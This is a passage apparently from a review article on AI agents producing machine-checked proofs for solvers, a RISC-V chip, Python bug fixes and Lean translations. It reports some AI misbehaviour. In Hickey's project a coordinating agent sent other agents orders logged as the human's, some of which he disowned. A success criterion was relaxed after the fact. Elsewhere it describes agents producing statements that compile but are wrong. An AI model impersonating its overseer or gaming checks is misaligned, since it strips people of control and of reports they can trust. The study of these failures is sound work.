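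The agents also had to extend the solvers to produce certificates. For arithmetic, z3 now supplies numbers that work much like hints. Suppose a query requires 2x + y ≤ 4, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1. Doubling the second inequality and adding the third gives 2x + y ≥ 5, which contradicts the first. The solver must find the multipliers (here 1, 2 and 1), but the checker only has to multiply and add. Where z3 cannot yet justify a step, it writes an explicit gap, and any proof that depends on the gap fails.

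Clingo, a solver for answer-set programming, produces certificates that a solution is optimal. In answer-set programming, users describe a problem as a set of rules. Security researchers have used such solvers to look for attacks on protocols. The certificate contains the best solution found and a proof that the problem becomes unsatisfiable if a better solution is required.

### Coverage and speed

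The farm certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the one bit-vector checker accepted the other 16. For each query, another program confirmed that the last stage of Verus's translation was correct.

Three of the 20 packages were the farm's own Rust checkers, which account for 3,533 of the queries. Including them matters because Verus had used z3 to verify them, so the farm would otherwise have depended on the solver it was meant to replace. The other 17 packages were examples that Philipp or the agents had written, so the result shows little about other people's software. Philipp warns against using the figure to predict coverage of arbitrary code.

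The test of clingo was broader, with 16,015 runs on about 3,400 programs. In 322 runs, clingo didn't write a proof because the chosen options weren't supported. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the other 15,693 runs, and the remaining 31 produced no valid proof.

Checking was fairly quick. Certifying the Verus queries and validating their translation took about 22 minutes on a laptop, compared with 23 for Verus's own work. The ratio varied widely, and for one package Verus took 75 seconds while the checks took 545. On large SAT proofs, the farm's verified LRAT checker matched lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker, when both used one thread. When the farm's checker used eight threads, it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. It was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr, an earlier verified checker, but cake_lpr's proof extends down to the machine code, while the farm's checker relies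 on the Rust compiler. The timings are approximate because the laptop was doing other work during the tests.

### Errors in existing solvers and checkers

Comparing the new checkers with existing tools exposed errors in three proof checkers and five solvers. A checker distributed with drat-trim accepted an empty clause without hints, so it passed a false refutation of a satisfiable formula. drat-trim itself read −010 as octal, turning it into −8, and so accepted a false refutation. Heule and colleagues had relied on drat-trim in 2016, which makes the later recheck of the triples proof with a verified checker more valuable.

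Several solvers gave wrong answers. In one query, z3 had to find a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and for which B ∪ B has four members. The full set {0, 1, 2, 3} works, but z3 answered "unsatisfiable" with its default settings. clasp, the solver inside clingo, reported that a program with two solutions had none, and in another case declared a solution optimal when a better one existed. Philipp reported most of the errors on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both clasp errors, and z3's maintainers had closed all three z3 reports, two of them with a fix.

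A new SMT solver called Sundance made a different kind of mistake by proving the wrong formula unsatisfiable. Philipp gave it a script with instructions to assume x = 1, withdraw that assumption, assume x = 2 and then check whether the remaining requirements were satisfiable. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and produced a valid proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. The farm's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because the formula it received was unsatisfiable. To prevent this mistake, the farm's SMT checkers read the original script themselves and reject proofs that use assumptions not in force at the point of the satisfiability check.

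### What people read, and what nobody read

The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for the checkers. People reviewed the specifications and their mirrors, which come to 5,084 lines, or about 25 hours of reading at 200 lines an hour. Nobody read the parsers, which turn input files into the formulas the checkers work on.

| Part of the farm | Lines of specification and mirror for people to review | Lines of trusted parsers and supporting code nobody read |
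|---|---|---|
| SAT proofs (LRAT) | 302 | 324 |
| SMT proofs | 1,600 | 3,174 |
| Answer-set proofs | 1,301 | 2,405 |
| Bit-vectors and floating point | 895 | 858 |
| Verus's translation into queries | 986 | 547 |

Someone who uses only the reference checker for SAT proofs needs to read just 26 lines of specification, because the meaning of a clause is simple. Most of the reading is about the richer languages people use to express real problems.

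A faulty parser could lead a checker to certify the wrong formula, as happened with Sundance. Philipp relies on second implementations and systematic testing to catch such faults, but the parser for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers has no second implementation. When a reviewer planted 18 errors in it, the agents' original tests missed 15, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

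Separate agents also reviewed the specification for Verus's translation and found serious errors. The specification failed four of its six reviews, even though the farm's own validator reported complete success each time. In the fourth review, an agent built a false query that the farm marked as both validated and certified, because two of the farm's programs read the same symbol differently. Philipp also planted defects to test the farm's safeguards, and the verified checkers performed better than the tools that enforced the farm's rules.

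Freezing a specification prevents an agent from weakening it later but doesn't make it correct. Even published standards contained mistakes. For example, one definition in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, had a misplaced parenthesis, so the farm's specifications had to follow the evidently intended meaning. Nobody has proved that the mirrors match the Isabelle originals, but people reviewed them, and agents compared the two checkers' behaviour on many test cases.

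The farm also relies on the early stages of Verus's translation being correct. Philipp knows of three bugs there that let Verus accept a false claim about an ordinary program. These bugs produce queries that really are unsatisfiable, so the farm certifies them. The farm's own checkers do not use the affected features, but a user's program might.

Philipp's most general reservation is that almost all the agents ran the same model. The "independent" reviews were done in separate sessions by agents that didn't see each other's output, but those agents could still share a misunderstanding. This is less of a danger for proofs, since different programs check them, but the same misunderstanding could affect a specification, its parser and the agents' reviews of both. Philipp suggests using a different family of models for one member of each pair.

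## A processor designed by AI agents

Reviewers of Philipp's verification farm still had more than 5,000 lines to read. A project in the summer of 2026 tried to shorten such reviews by having AI agents restate each specification more simply and prove that the restatement follows from the original. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one person directing five AI agents went from an empty repository to a chip design in five weeks. The chip includes a small processor that follows RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Hickey read none of the proofs and wrote none of the hardware code.

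Few people could have run this project. Jason Hickey worked on chips for network switches in the 1980s, taught at Caltech and helped to build a proof assistant called MetaPRL. The agents were Claude models on consumer subscriptions, one each for coordination, mathematics, the compiler, the silicon and evidence. Hickey had set out to study the twin prime conjecture, and the agents spent most of the five weeks on mathematics. They produced more than 320,000 lines of Lean, including formal proofs of many known theorems about prime numbers. They took about seven days to design the chip and write a compiler and a small program for running several tasks at once.

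### Five artifacts for every task

Hickey calls the procedure the Salt method. It starts with a written objective in ordinary language. Agents look for gaps and contradictions in it, a recorded interview settles what the person wants, and the answers become a list of requirements with criteria for success. For each task, an agent then returns five things:

1. **An implementation**, such as a program or a circuit.
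2. **A formal specification**, S.
3. **A proof** that the implementation meets S, which Lean's kernel checks.
4. **Tests**, including some that ought to fail, to show that the proof rules something out.
5. **A readable certificate**, which is a simpler statement S′ with a proof, also for the kernel to check, that S implies S′.

Certificates in the earlier sections were evidence for a program to check. The statement in this one is for a person to read.

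Other rules protect the specification. An agent that can't prove a statement may not weaken it, and every statement must list the assumptions it relies on. Irreversible acts, such as submitting the chip or buying something, require a human. Hickey counts seven such acts during the project.

### What a readable certificate can leave out

Suppose a circuit limits the volume of a pair of headphones. Its specification S requires that for every input x, the output is x if x is at most 85, and 85 otherwise. An agent offers the restatement S′, "The output is never above 85." S implies S′, because the output is either 85 or an x that is at most 85. The kernel would reject any proof that S implies "The output is never above 80," because S requires an output of 82 when the input is 82.

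The circuit meets S, and anything that meets S also meets S′, so someone who reads only S′ can rely on it. That reader learns only part of what the agents proved. Both proofs are necessary. A contradictory S would imply any restatement, but no circuit could meet it, so the proof that the circuit meets S rules out a contradiction.

The agent also can't use the certificate to hide an assumption that the conclusion needs. If S covered only inputs up to 100, it would not imply that the output is at most 85 for every input, so the agent would have to state that limit in S′ too.

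But S′ is also true of headphones that never make a sound, so it doesn't show that the music plays. Omissions from S′ can also have worse consequences. If S mistakenly requires an output of 85 whenever the battery is low, whatever the input, S′ still follows and the kernel accepts both proofs. The reader would not discover the mistake until the battery ran low.

It therefore matters a lot who chooses S′, because an agent may pick a restatement that is easy to read but misses the problem. The reader can supply one instead. Hickey describes the most common kind of certificate as a test promoted to a theorem. The reader writes down an expected result, such as "with a low battery and an input of 0, the output is 0", and asks for a proof that S implies it. The faulty S implies the opposite, so the request fails and exposes the mistake. This works only for cases the reader thinks to ask about.

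The guarantee also covers only the formal version of S′, so an agent's explanation in English can still be wrong. In a later experiment, reported in *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026), agents explained their own Lean statements in prose. AI readers scored 915 sentences and judged 39 of them false (about 4%), though up to about ten of those judgments could be the readers' own mistakes.

The certificates for the compiler, the chip and the related software come to 1,884 lines of Lean. At the 200 lines an hour used earlier, a person could read them in at most nine and a half hours. The repository also holds 22,679 lines that agents wrote directly in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Reading those would take about 113 hours at the same rate.

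### From Lean to logic gates

A chip design passes through several forms before it is manufactured. The Verilog describes what each storage element holds from one clock tick to the next. A synthesis tool turns the Verilog into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and other tools then arrange the gates on the silicon. An error at any of these steps could mean that what the agents proved in Lean is not true of the finished chip.

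| What must match | What checks it |
|---|---|
| The specification and the circuit that Lean emits | Lean's kernel |
| The emitted circuit and the Verilog that the chip tools read | A SAT solver, through the open-source toolkit Yosys |
| That Verilog and the netlist | A SAT solver, through Yosys |

To compare two circuits, the tool feeds both the same inputs and adds logic that outputs 1 if their results ever differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter, and the solver has to show that it can never output 1. (Hickey counts the miter for synthesis as a link of its own, which makes four.)

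A certificate of the kind Philipp's checkers accept would remove the need to trust the solver here, but not the need to trust the code that turns both circuits into a formula. Three different agents built the chain's checkers. The checkers disagreed twice, and the project had to reconcile them byte by byte.

Hickey used solvers here because, as of 11 August 2026, no public tool could import arbitrary Verilog into Lean, so the kernel had nothing to check. The project's importer handled only netlists from the project's own tools. *Rtl2lean* (July 2026) comes close to a general importer. It translates SystemVerilog, an extended form of Verilog, into Lean, and its developers tried it on six designs. With such a translator, the kernel could check proofs about the hardware code itself, but people would have to trust the translator unless someone proved it correct.

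### 288 flip-flops out of 902

The chain starts with the circuits that Lean emitted, which make up less than half of the chip. They are three cells that multiply numbers and add up the results, as a neural network does, and three serialisers that send the results out one bit at a time. The agents also proved in Lean that the routing schedule for the switch between the cells is correct, a result that goes back to a theorem Hickey published in 1990.

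Hickey measured the share by counting flip-flops, the elements that store one bit each. The version submitted on 10 August had 902, of which 288 (31.9%) came from designs that Lean emitted. The other 614 came from Verilog that the agents wrote directly. The share was higher before synthesis, at 352 of 966 (36.4%), because synthesis removed a fourth multiplying cell that was switched off.

The agent-written part includes the RISC-V processor, which sits in the middle of the stack. The compiler comes with proofs about the instructions it produces, but Hickey reports no proof that the processor carries out those instructions correctly.

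Even the proof about the multiplying cells is conditional. In the chip's datasheet, *Neural dataflow fabric*, Hickey explains that the proof of signed addition assumes the cells receive their signals in a specified order. The proofs don't cover the circuit that produces this order, the logic that connects the chip to its pins, or the logic that joins the switch to everything else. The datasheet describes these parts as "hand-written", though according to the main paper no person wrote any of the Verilog.

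The 31.9% figure describes an earlier layout than the one that went to the factory. A revision on 19 August had 1,468 flip-flops, and the named multiplying cells and serialisers still accounted for 288 of them. That would be about 20%, but Hickey gives no percentage because nobody had repeated the tracing on the new layout. Of the logic cells in that version, 12.9% came from Lean and 61.9% from agent-written Verilog. Design tools added the rest to fix timing and distribute the clock.

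### A fault outside the proofs

A third version followed in September, after the project found a fault in the circuit that connects the processor to memory. An outside computer can send the chip a pulse to bring it back into step. If the pulse arrived at the wrong moment, the processor repeated a memory operation it had already finished and lost the instruction it was fetching. Hickey reports sending one pulse at each of 121 possible moments. At 20 of them, the chip repeated a completed write to memory. On 6 September, the day before submissions closed, the project added one flip-flop and changed one assignment, which reduced the number of repeated writes from 20 to zero.

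The fault was in Verilog that no proof covered. The equivalence checks couldn't have found it, because they pass any netlist that matches the design, even if the design is faulty.

The repair also shifted the layout slightly, leaving three signals that each drove 11 or 12 inputs, above the limit of 10. On 28 August the project had agreed to accept at most one such signal. It now raised that allowance to three. Hickey had approved shipping the design, but nobody had asked about the allowance, so the change took effect by default, without a human decision. The three signals are probably harmless, since the slowest path through the chip has 8 nanoseconds to spare in a 55-nanosecond clock cycle. Still, the Salt method sets criteria in advance so that nobody can redefine success afterwards, and here the project changed a criterion after the result was in.

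The chip is on a production run organised by Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures many small designs together. Hickey gives the estimated delivery date as 12 May 2027, so all the results so far come from proofs, solvers and simulation.

### What the project cost

Hickey can't give a cost in dollars per theorem, because the subscriptions don't charge for each request. The detailed records cover only the last 4.86 days, after the agents had proved all the main theorems. In that time, nights included, the agents produced 28.07 million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) and inserted 56,951 lines of Lean. Hickey puts this at 376 tokens per line, but dividing the two totals gives about 493. The tokens include planning and prose as well as proofs.

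Hickey was engaged for 37 hours and 21 minutes of that period, or about 7.7 hours a day. Those are full-time hours, although Hickey also describes the design work as fitting into evenings and weekends. The figure counts gaps of up to 20 minutes as engaged time, so it measures presence rather than attention.

An earlier count came to 44 hours and 25 minutes, but some of the typing it attributed to Hickey came from the coordinating agent. That agent was sending the other agents messages that the logs recorded as Hickey's, including orders that he explicitly disowned. This is a more serious problem than the miscounted hours, because the method reserves the important decisions for a person.

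The chip and compiler needed closer supervision than the mathematics. In their repository, 24.4% of the changes were made during stretches of an hour or more without human input, compared with 43% for the mathematics.

Partway through, the project measured how much overhead verification added, and claimed internally that it had avoided the usual 10 to 100 times. A second run changed the measured overhead by a factor of 52, and the project withdrew the claim the same day. One of the three runs fell within the 10 to 100 range. Hickey deserves credit for publishing this, but the project has no usable estimate of verification overhead.

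### Does verification now pay for itself?

Hickey argues that verification used to add work but, with AI, now saves it. Agents work too fast for anyone to review everything, so one person can direct them only if a kernel checks the results. This argument is convincing for the mathematics, because the agents made 2,087 sets of changes in 37 days and no single person could have read all those proofs carefully.

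The chip is weaker evidence because more than two-thirds of its flip-flops came from Verilog that had not been proved correct. The agents produced that Verilog as quickly as the verified part. Verification gave good reason to trust the multiplying cells, but the rest of the chip was sent to the factory unverified.

Hickey also reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. This follows from using a sound kernel, but it doesn't show that the proved statements were the right ones. During the mathematical work, the agents' checks caught many other errors, including wrong claims about measurements and mistakes in formal statements. These errors are numbered up to 256 in the log, but we can't tell from it how many others the checks missed.

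The project had no comparison group, and its only human participant designed the method and kept the records. Hickey accepts that it shows only that such a project is possible. The later SaltBench experiment had a comparison group, but it tested software rather than hardware and used a reduced version of the method. Agents running Claude Opus 5 built five small components in Rust, including a checksum and a compression routine. Some received plain instructions, and others also had to specify and verify their code with Verus. There were three runs for each combination of component and instructions.

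Verification cost more on all five components (p = 0.0312 on a one-sided test, which could not have shown that verification was significantly cheaper). Hickey warns against quoting any multiple as the result. The cost of identical runs varied by more than the smallest difference between the groups, and with three runs each the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a factor of two. When both groups received a ready-made formal specification, verification cost more on three of four components, too few to support a conclusion. Hickey decided afterwards to run hidden tests, which showed no clear difference between the groups either, as 35 of the 36 programs with a verdict passed.

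These results count against the simplest version of the claim, that verifying is cheaper for the agents themselves, but they don't settle whether it saves money overall. Hickey's argument depends on the reviewer's time, which the experiment didn't measure, and a proof covers inputs that the hidden tests don't include. A reviewer could read components this small without much trouble, though, so any saving would have to come from larger systems.

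### Other work on AI-written hardware

Other researchers have worked on the link between a processor and its instructions, which Hickey's chip lacks. Modern processors often run instructions out of order to save time, and when several cores share memory, one core may see another's writes in an unexpected order. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves in Rocq that such a design, with any number of cores, allows only behaviour that a simpler, in-order description also allows.

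AI agents wrote most of those proof scripts, but they needed human approval to change the agreed design or specification. They also found a mistake in the specification of the out-of-order core. They showed examples of behaviour that the in-order description forbids and proposed the correct fix.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) started with the software. Their agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,593 lines of C and assembly code, against a formal description of RISC-V written in the Sail language. According to Hickey, the work took 93 days, 2,062 hours of Claude's running time and less than $3,000 in subscriptions, and produced nearly 1.2 million lines of proof. seL4 has a similar amount of code and took 11 person-years to verify, though the two proofs establish different things and two experts directed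 the AI project throughout.

The xv6 proof assumes that the processor behaves as the Sail description requires. The team tests this assumption on a simulated version of CVA6, an open RISC-V processor. The team also found a bug in the software that converts Sail descriptions into Lean, so others who rely on such a conversion have good reason to test it too.

When agents write Verilog directly, engineers can check it with solvers, without a proof assistant. To extend a bounded check to every clock cycle, someone has to find invariants, as the seL4 team did. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026) gives that job to AI agents. A wrong invariant does no harm as long as the solver has to prove each one before using it. *CircuitProver* (2026) and *Rtl2lean* use Lean instead and build libraries of proved facts about circuits. In tests of Rtl2lean,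 agents could reuse about 80% of the supporting facts, which should reduce the work needed for later proofs.

Designing the hardware is still difficult for AI. On a deliberately hard benchmark from Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents, the best agent scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

Some companies nevertheless claim much more than Hickey does. In August 2026 Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and "fully verified" an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. The design was running on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, and the company had not yet manufactured it. According to company figures in a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, the tests covered more than 95% of the code and the planned functions, and the first version to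 run on the FPGA had no known faults.

Coverage measures how much of a design the tests exercise, not whether the expected answers are right. The same AI system wrote the hardware code, the tests and the formal checks, so if it misread the architects' specification, it could have built the same mistake into all three.

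## Software repairs with machine-checked proofs

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI system can specify and prove its own repairs to real software. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix 500 reported problems in widely used Python projects. In some runs it also had to prove its fix correct, against either a specification they supplied or one it wrote itself.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

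Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and an AI writes this specification in Lean:

```
def SortSpec (input output : List Nat) : Prop :=
  output.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

It requires each number in the output to be no larger than any number after it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof takes one line. The specification also has to mention the input:

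```
def SortSpec (input output : List Nat) : Prop :=
  output.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ output.Perm input
```

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other, so every number appears the same number of times in both. For the input 3, 1, 3, only the output 1, 3, 3 now passes. Requiring only that both lists contain the same numbers would wrongly let 1, 3 pass.

An obvious test of a specification is whether it accepts a correct program and rejects the faulty one. The first version passes that test if the faulty program left its list unsorted. But it also accepts a program that returns nothing, and someone has to think of trying such a program to find the gap. The second version would still describe the wrong order if the request was for the largest number first.

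### Specifications for 500 bug reports

The 500 problems are all of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues that people had already checked for suitability. Each issue comes with the project developers' fix and hidden tests that a new fix must pass. Most of these developer fixes are small, with a median of four added lines in one file.

Ma and colleagues also tried 266 issues from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, that had much larger fixes, and succeeded with 242. In 22 of the other 24, the developers had only renamed or moved code, or made some other change that didn't affect the values the program computes, so no specification of those values could distinguish the old code from the new.

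AI agents wrote the specifications with the developers' fix and the hidden tests in front of them. For each issue they also wrote a corrected version of the affected code, which had to pass verification, and a version with the original fault, which had to fail. They did this separately for three verifiers:

- **Nagini** checks annotated Python with an SMT solver.
- **Velvet** is a small programming language inside Lean that also relies on an SMT solver.
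- **Lean** checks a complete proof with its kernel.

The agents wrote a fourth version in structured English, for comparison.

A fix usually calls functions that it doesn't change. Verifying them all would be too much work, so the agents wrote down their assumptions about these functions and tested them by running the real code. The Nagini specifications needed 264 such assumptions across the 500 issues, and the Lean specifications needed only three.

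The agents then tried to find flaws in each specification without changing it, as in Philipp's verification farm. They made 25,457 small changes to the corrected programs, such as swapping one operator for another, and the verifiers rejected 99.17% of the results. The agents also wrote 23,482 right and wrong programs, and the verifiers judged every one correctly. Checking these programs took 87 hours of verifier time, compared with 8.4 hours for the corrected programs.

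The proof covers a model of the changed code, not the Python that runs. A separate Python patch makes the same change in the project. The agents compared their models with the real code on about 188 million inputs and found no disagreement, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this testing doesn't prove that the models match the code. Most of the remaining bugs in earlier verified systems were in places like this, where proved code met unproved code.

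### Scores with and without a specification

Opus 4.8 received the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, with the later history removed. It could run the project's existing tests but not the hidden ones. Depending on the run, it could also use a verifier, see which functions and files needed changing, or see the specification without the corrected program and its proof.

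| What the model had to work with | What counted as success | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue and the code | Hidden tests | 85.0% (no verifier) | | |
| Also the functions and files to change | Hidden tests | 88.2% (no verifier) | | |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | Hidden tests | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| The same | Hidden tests and proof | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
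| A verifier and a supplied specification | Hidden tests | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| The same | Hidden tests and proof | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% |

Where success required a proof, a majority of three AI judges also had to agree that the verified program and the Python patch did the same thing.

Writing its own specification didn't help the model fix more issues, and with Nagini it more than doubled the number of tokens the model read. Giving the model a specification raised its average score from 85% to 95%. Part of that gain came from learning where to make the change, which any specification reveals. The rest was about 7 points in the main results but about 4 in an appendix that averages four repeated runs, because the model did better there than in the main results when told only where to look.

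The model had little trouble with the proofs, and it didn't complete them by weakening the supplied specifications. In four runs with Nagini, its submissions kept at least 99.9% of the supplied requirements. Since then, however, 447 of the 500 Nagini specifications have changed in at least one requirement, so the scores apply to earlier versions.

The gain also disappeared on the larger fixes from SWE-bench Pro, where the model solved 61.2% of issues unaided, 55.8% to 59.9% with a supplied specification, and about 50% when it had to write its own. Ma and colleagues suspect that the specification drew the model's attention to one part of a change that had to be made in many places.

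They also used AI to look for faults in patches that had passed the hidden tests. A fault counted only if a new test failed on the model's patch and passed on the developers' fix. This lowered the unaided score from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the passing patches were faulty. That figure needs some caution because an appendix states that nobody ran this audit. For a similar audit of patches written alongside requirements in structured English, the paper gives the faulty share as 29% in one place and 32% in another.

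### A correct proof of the wrong fix

One of the issues concerned a Django form that lets users pick a date. Django is a framework for building websites. If someone entered a year such as 1234567821345678, the site crashed. Django already had code that handled impossible dates by returning the user's numbers as text, but enormous years caused a different kind of error, which that code didn't catch.

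Opus made the existing code catch both errors. This stopped the crash, but the form returned "1234567821345678-1-1" and the patch failed the hidden tests. The developers had instead made the form return "0-0-0", which Django then rejects as an invalid date.

Nagini accepted the model's proof at the first attempt, in 27 seconds. The specification the model had written allowed two outcomes, a formatted date if the date was valid and a "fallback" if it wasn't. It didn't define the fallback's text, so both the model's fix and the developers' fix satisfy it. In the same run of 500 issues, 69 submissions had a valid proof but a patch that failed the tests.

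In another experiment the model only had to write a specification and a program that met it. It nearly always proved that the program met the specification, but AI judges accepted only 46% of the specifications for Nagini, 60% for Velvet and 61% for Lean. The rejected specifications were usually right about the behaviour they covered but, like the one above, left out something the issue required. Results also varied between runs. Over four runs with Nagini, the model wrote an acceptable specification every time for 24% of the issues, never for 28%, and only sometimes for the rest.

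The date form was also one of the issues in this experiment. The model left out the same thing, and all three judges rejected its specification for that reason. But the judges could see the developers' fix, and their explanations cite it and its test. The bug report was about the crash, so to satisfy the judges, the model would have had to work out which text the developers would choose. Some of these failures may therefore come more from vague bug reports than from careless specifications.

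### What an audit by AI agents can establish

Before releasing the specifications, Ma and colleagues had AI auditors try to break them in four ways. The auditors did not have access to the developers' fix. The counts cover both benchmarks and include each language version of an issue as a separate item.

| What the auditor tried to do | Failed | Succeeded | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a wrong program that still satisfies the specification | 2,997 | 2 | 2 |
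| Describe a situation in which the specification and the issue disagree | 3,002 | 0 | 0 |
| Find a step where the verified program and the Python patch differ | 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Work out the fix from what the model would be shown | 2,984 | 18 | 0 |

(The first row adds up to 3,001, although the paper gives 3,002 for every role.)

When the first kind of attack succeeds, anyone can confirm it by running the wrong program through the verifier and seeing it pass. One Django issue needed only one new line, which cleared an object's identifier after the object had been deleted from the database. An early specification for this fix accepted two wrong programs. Both relied on information that would have required an extra database query, which the hidden tests forbid. The agents rewrote the specification so that no program could read that information, and the auditors then tried 20 more programs.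 The only one that passed cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed. The auditors turned that program into a Python patch, which passed the hidden tests, so the specification had correctly accepted it.

The significance of a failed attack depends largely on how good the attacker was. The low counts are also a poor measure of how many mistakes the agents made at first, because attacks that succeeded during construction led to revisions of the specification and were left out of the table.

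The audit's count of zero disagreements between specifications and issues is hard to accept. In one issue for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the reporter complained that a list of probability thresholds could begin with a number above 1, and proposed capping the values at 1. The developers instead made the list begin with infinity. The specification follows the developers and requires infinity, so it contradicts the issue. Ma and colleagues discuss this conflict at length, yet the audit did not count it as a disagreement. The audit seems to have compared the specification with what the developers did, at least in this case.

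To test how reliable the auditing was, the researchers had a stronger model review 2,000 specifications that Opus had written while fixing issues. It rejected 63.6% of them. Its three separate votes on each specification usually agreed (a Fleiss kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The verdicts also predicted results on hidden tests that the reviewer couldn't see. Patches failed these tests 22.3% of the time when it rejected the accompanying specification, compared with 2.1% when it accepted it. But all three votes came from one model, and this exercise compared its verdicts only with each other and with test results, not with human judgments.

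### How often Lean statements are wrong

Mathematics provides better evidence about how AI judges compare with people. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A statement can compile and still be wrong, so they counted a translation as faithful only if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10.

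They studied one system most closely, an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's mathematical library and revise its work in response to Lean's error messages. Of its 227 translations, 198 compiled, and the two AI judges rejected 67 of those. Three people then reviewed all 67 without seeing the judges' grades. By majority vote, they found 54 wrong and 13 right, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong. The true figure is probably a little higher, because an expert who checked 70 translations that both judges had accepted found three of them wrong.

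One of the 54 concerned a nonempty set of square matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. In the textbook's version, such a set must contain the identity matrix. But when a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library uses the zero matrix as its inverse. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the translation without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. The human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, while GPT-5.2 gave it 6 and Gemini gave it 10.

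Across versions of the agent with different tools, access to Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but raised the share that the judges accepted by only 27 points. An agent that keeps revising until Lean stops reporting errors can end up with a valid statement that doesn't have the intended meaning.

To compare people and models more fairly, three reviewers graded translations that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had produced for 60 randomly chosen statements. One translation was missing, and the automatic rule agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of the other 59. Six of those 59 were easy to grade because they hadn't compiled. The rule agreed with the majority on 48 of the remaining 53. Any two reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases, so the models did about as well as another person would. The rule was more often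 too strict than too lenient. The majority agreed with 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections.

### When the judge is weaker than the translator

GPT-5.2 was less useful as a judge of newer models. It rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that had compiled. Zhang and colleagues had two other models review those rejections, and the reviewers found only four translation errors. They attributed the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2 or defects in the textbook statements. The review was also fallible. One reviewer was Opus 5.5, which was partly checking its own work, and the same procedure missed about one in six errors in translations that people had already labelled. But GPT-5.2 clearly made some mistakes, because in nine cases it gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent.

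This can happen even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of correct translations and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If 300 out of 1,000 translations are wrong, it rejects 270 of those and 70 correct ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of those and 99 correct ones, so the share falls to 8% and anyone following up the rejections would spend most of their time on false alarms. Nobody reviewed the newer models' accepted translations, so we don't know how many errors the judge missed.

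### Reading fewer lines

People who have to check specifications themselves benefit from having less to read, but formal specifications don't always shorten the reading. In SWE-Proof, a Nagini specification averaged about 29 lines, while the developers' fixes changed about 14. Specifications can be much longer in other fields. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of proofs about whether computer systems meet their deadlines, and reports that the full statement of one result, with its definitions and assumptions, often runs to several hundred lines.

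Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Lean-QuantumAlg*, tried to reduce how much people must read to check claims about quantum algorithms. These claims usually cover both what an algorithm achieves and how many operations it needs, and an AI's proofs of the two parts may not be about the same algorithm. For example, three CNOT gates can swap two quantum bits. An AI might prove that some circuit performs the swap, then justify the number of gates by proving that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, which has nothing to do with the circuit. Their framework calculates the number of operations from the same run of the algorithm that the correctness proof describes. A person reads the problem, the list of operations the algorithm may use and the final claim, and Lean checks the rest. The person needs to check the list carefully, because a procedure that takes many steps could appear on it as a single operation.

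AI agents used the framework to prove results about nine algorithms. For each one, less than 1% of the code needed human review, provided that someone had already audited the framework, and one audit covers all nine. For an attack on P-256, a widely used encryption standard, the share was 0.09% of 309,481 lines, or about 280 lines. Someone who didn't trust the framework would have to read 1.41%, or about 4,400 lines. At the 200 lines an hour used earlier, the first review would take about an hour and a half and the second about 22 hours.

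The percentages can mislead because they depend on the length of the proofs as well as the amount of reading. A longer proof of the same claim would lower the percentage without saving the reviewer any time. For the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, a textbook example, a reviewer who didn't trust the framework would have to read 11.86% of the code. That is a much larger share than 1.41%, but it is only about 3,100 lines.

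A count of lines also doesn't measure difficulty, as the paper points out. The count leaves out Lean's standard mathematical library, on the assumption that reviewers trust it. The mistake about matrices came from a short translation that misused a sound definition in that library. A reviewer could catch the mistake only by knowing what Lean does with a matrix that has no inverse.

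## Faults found in proof checkers in 2026

If Lean's kernel accepts only valid proofs, nobody could have proved the false statement about matrices. But in the summer of 2026, people working with AI found at least half a dozen faults that let the kernel accept invalid proofs.

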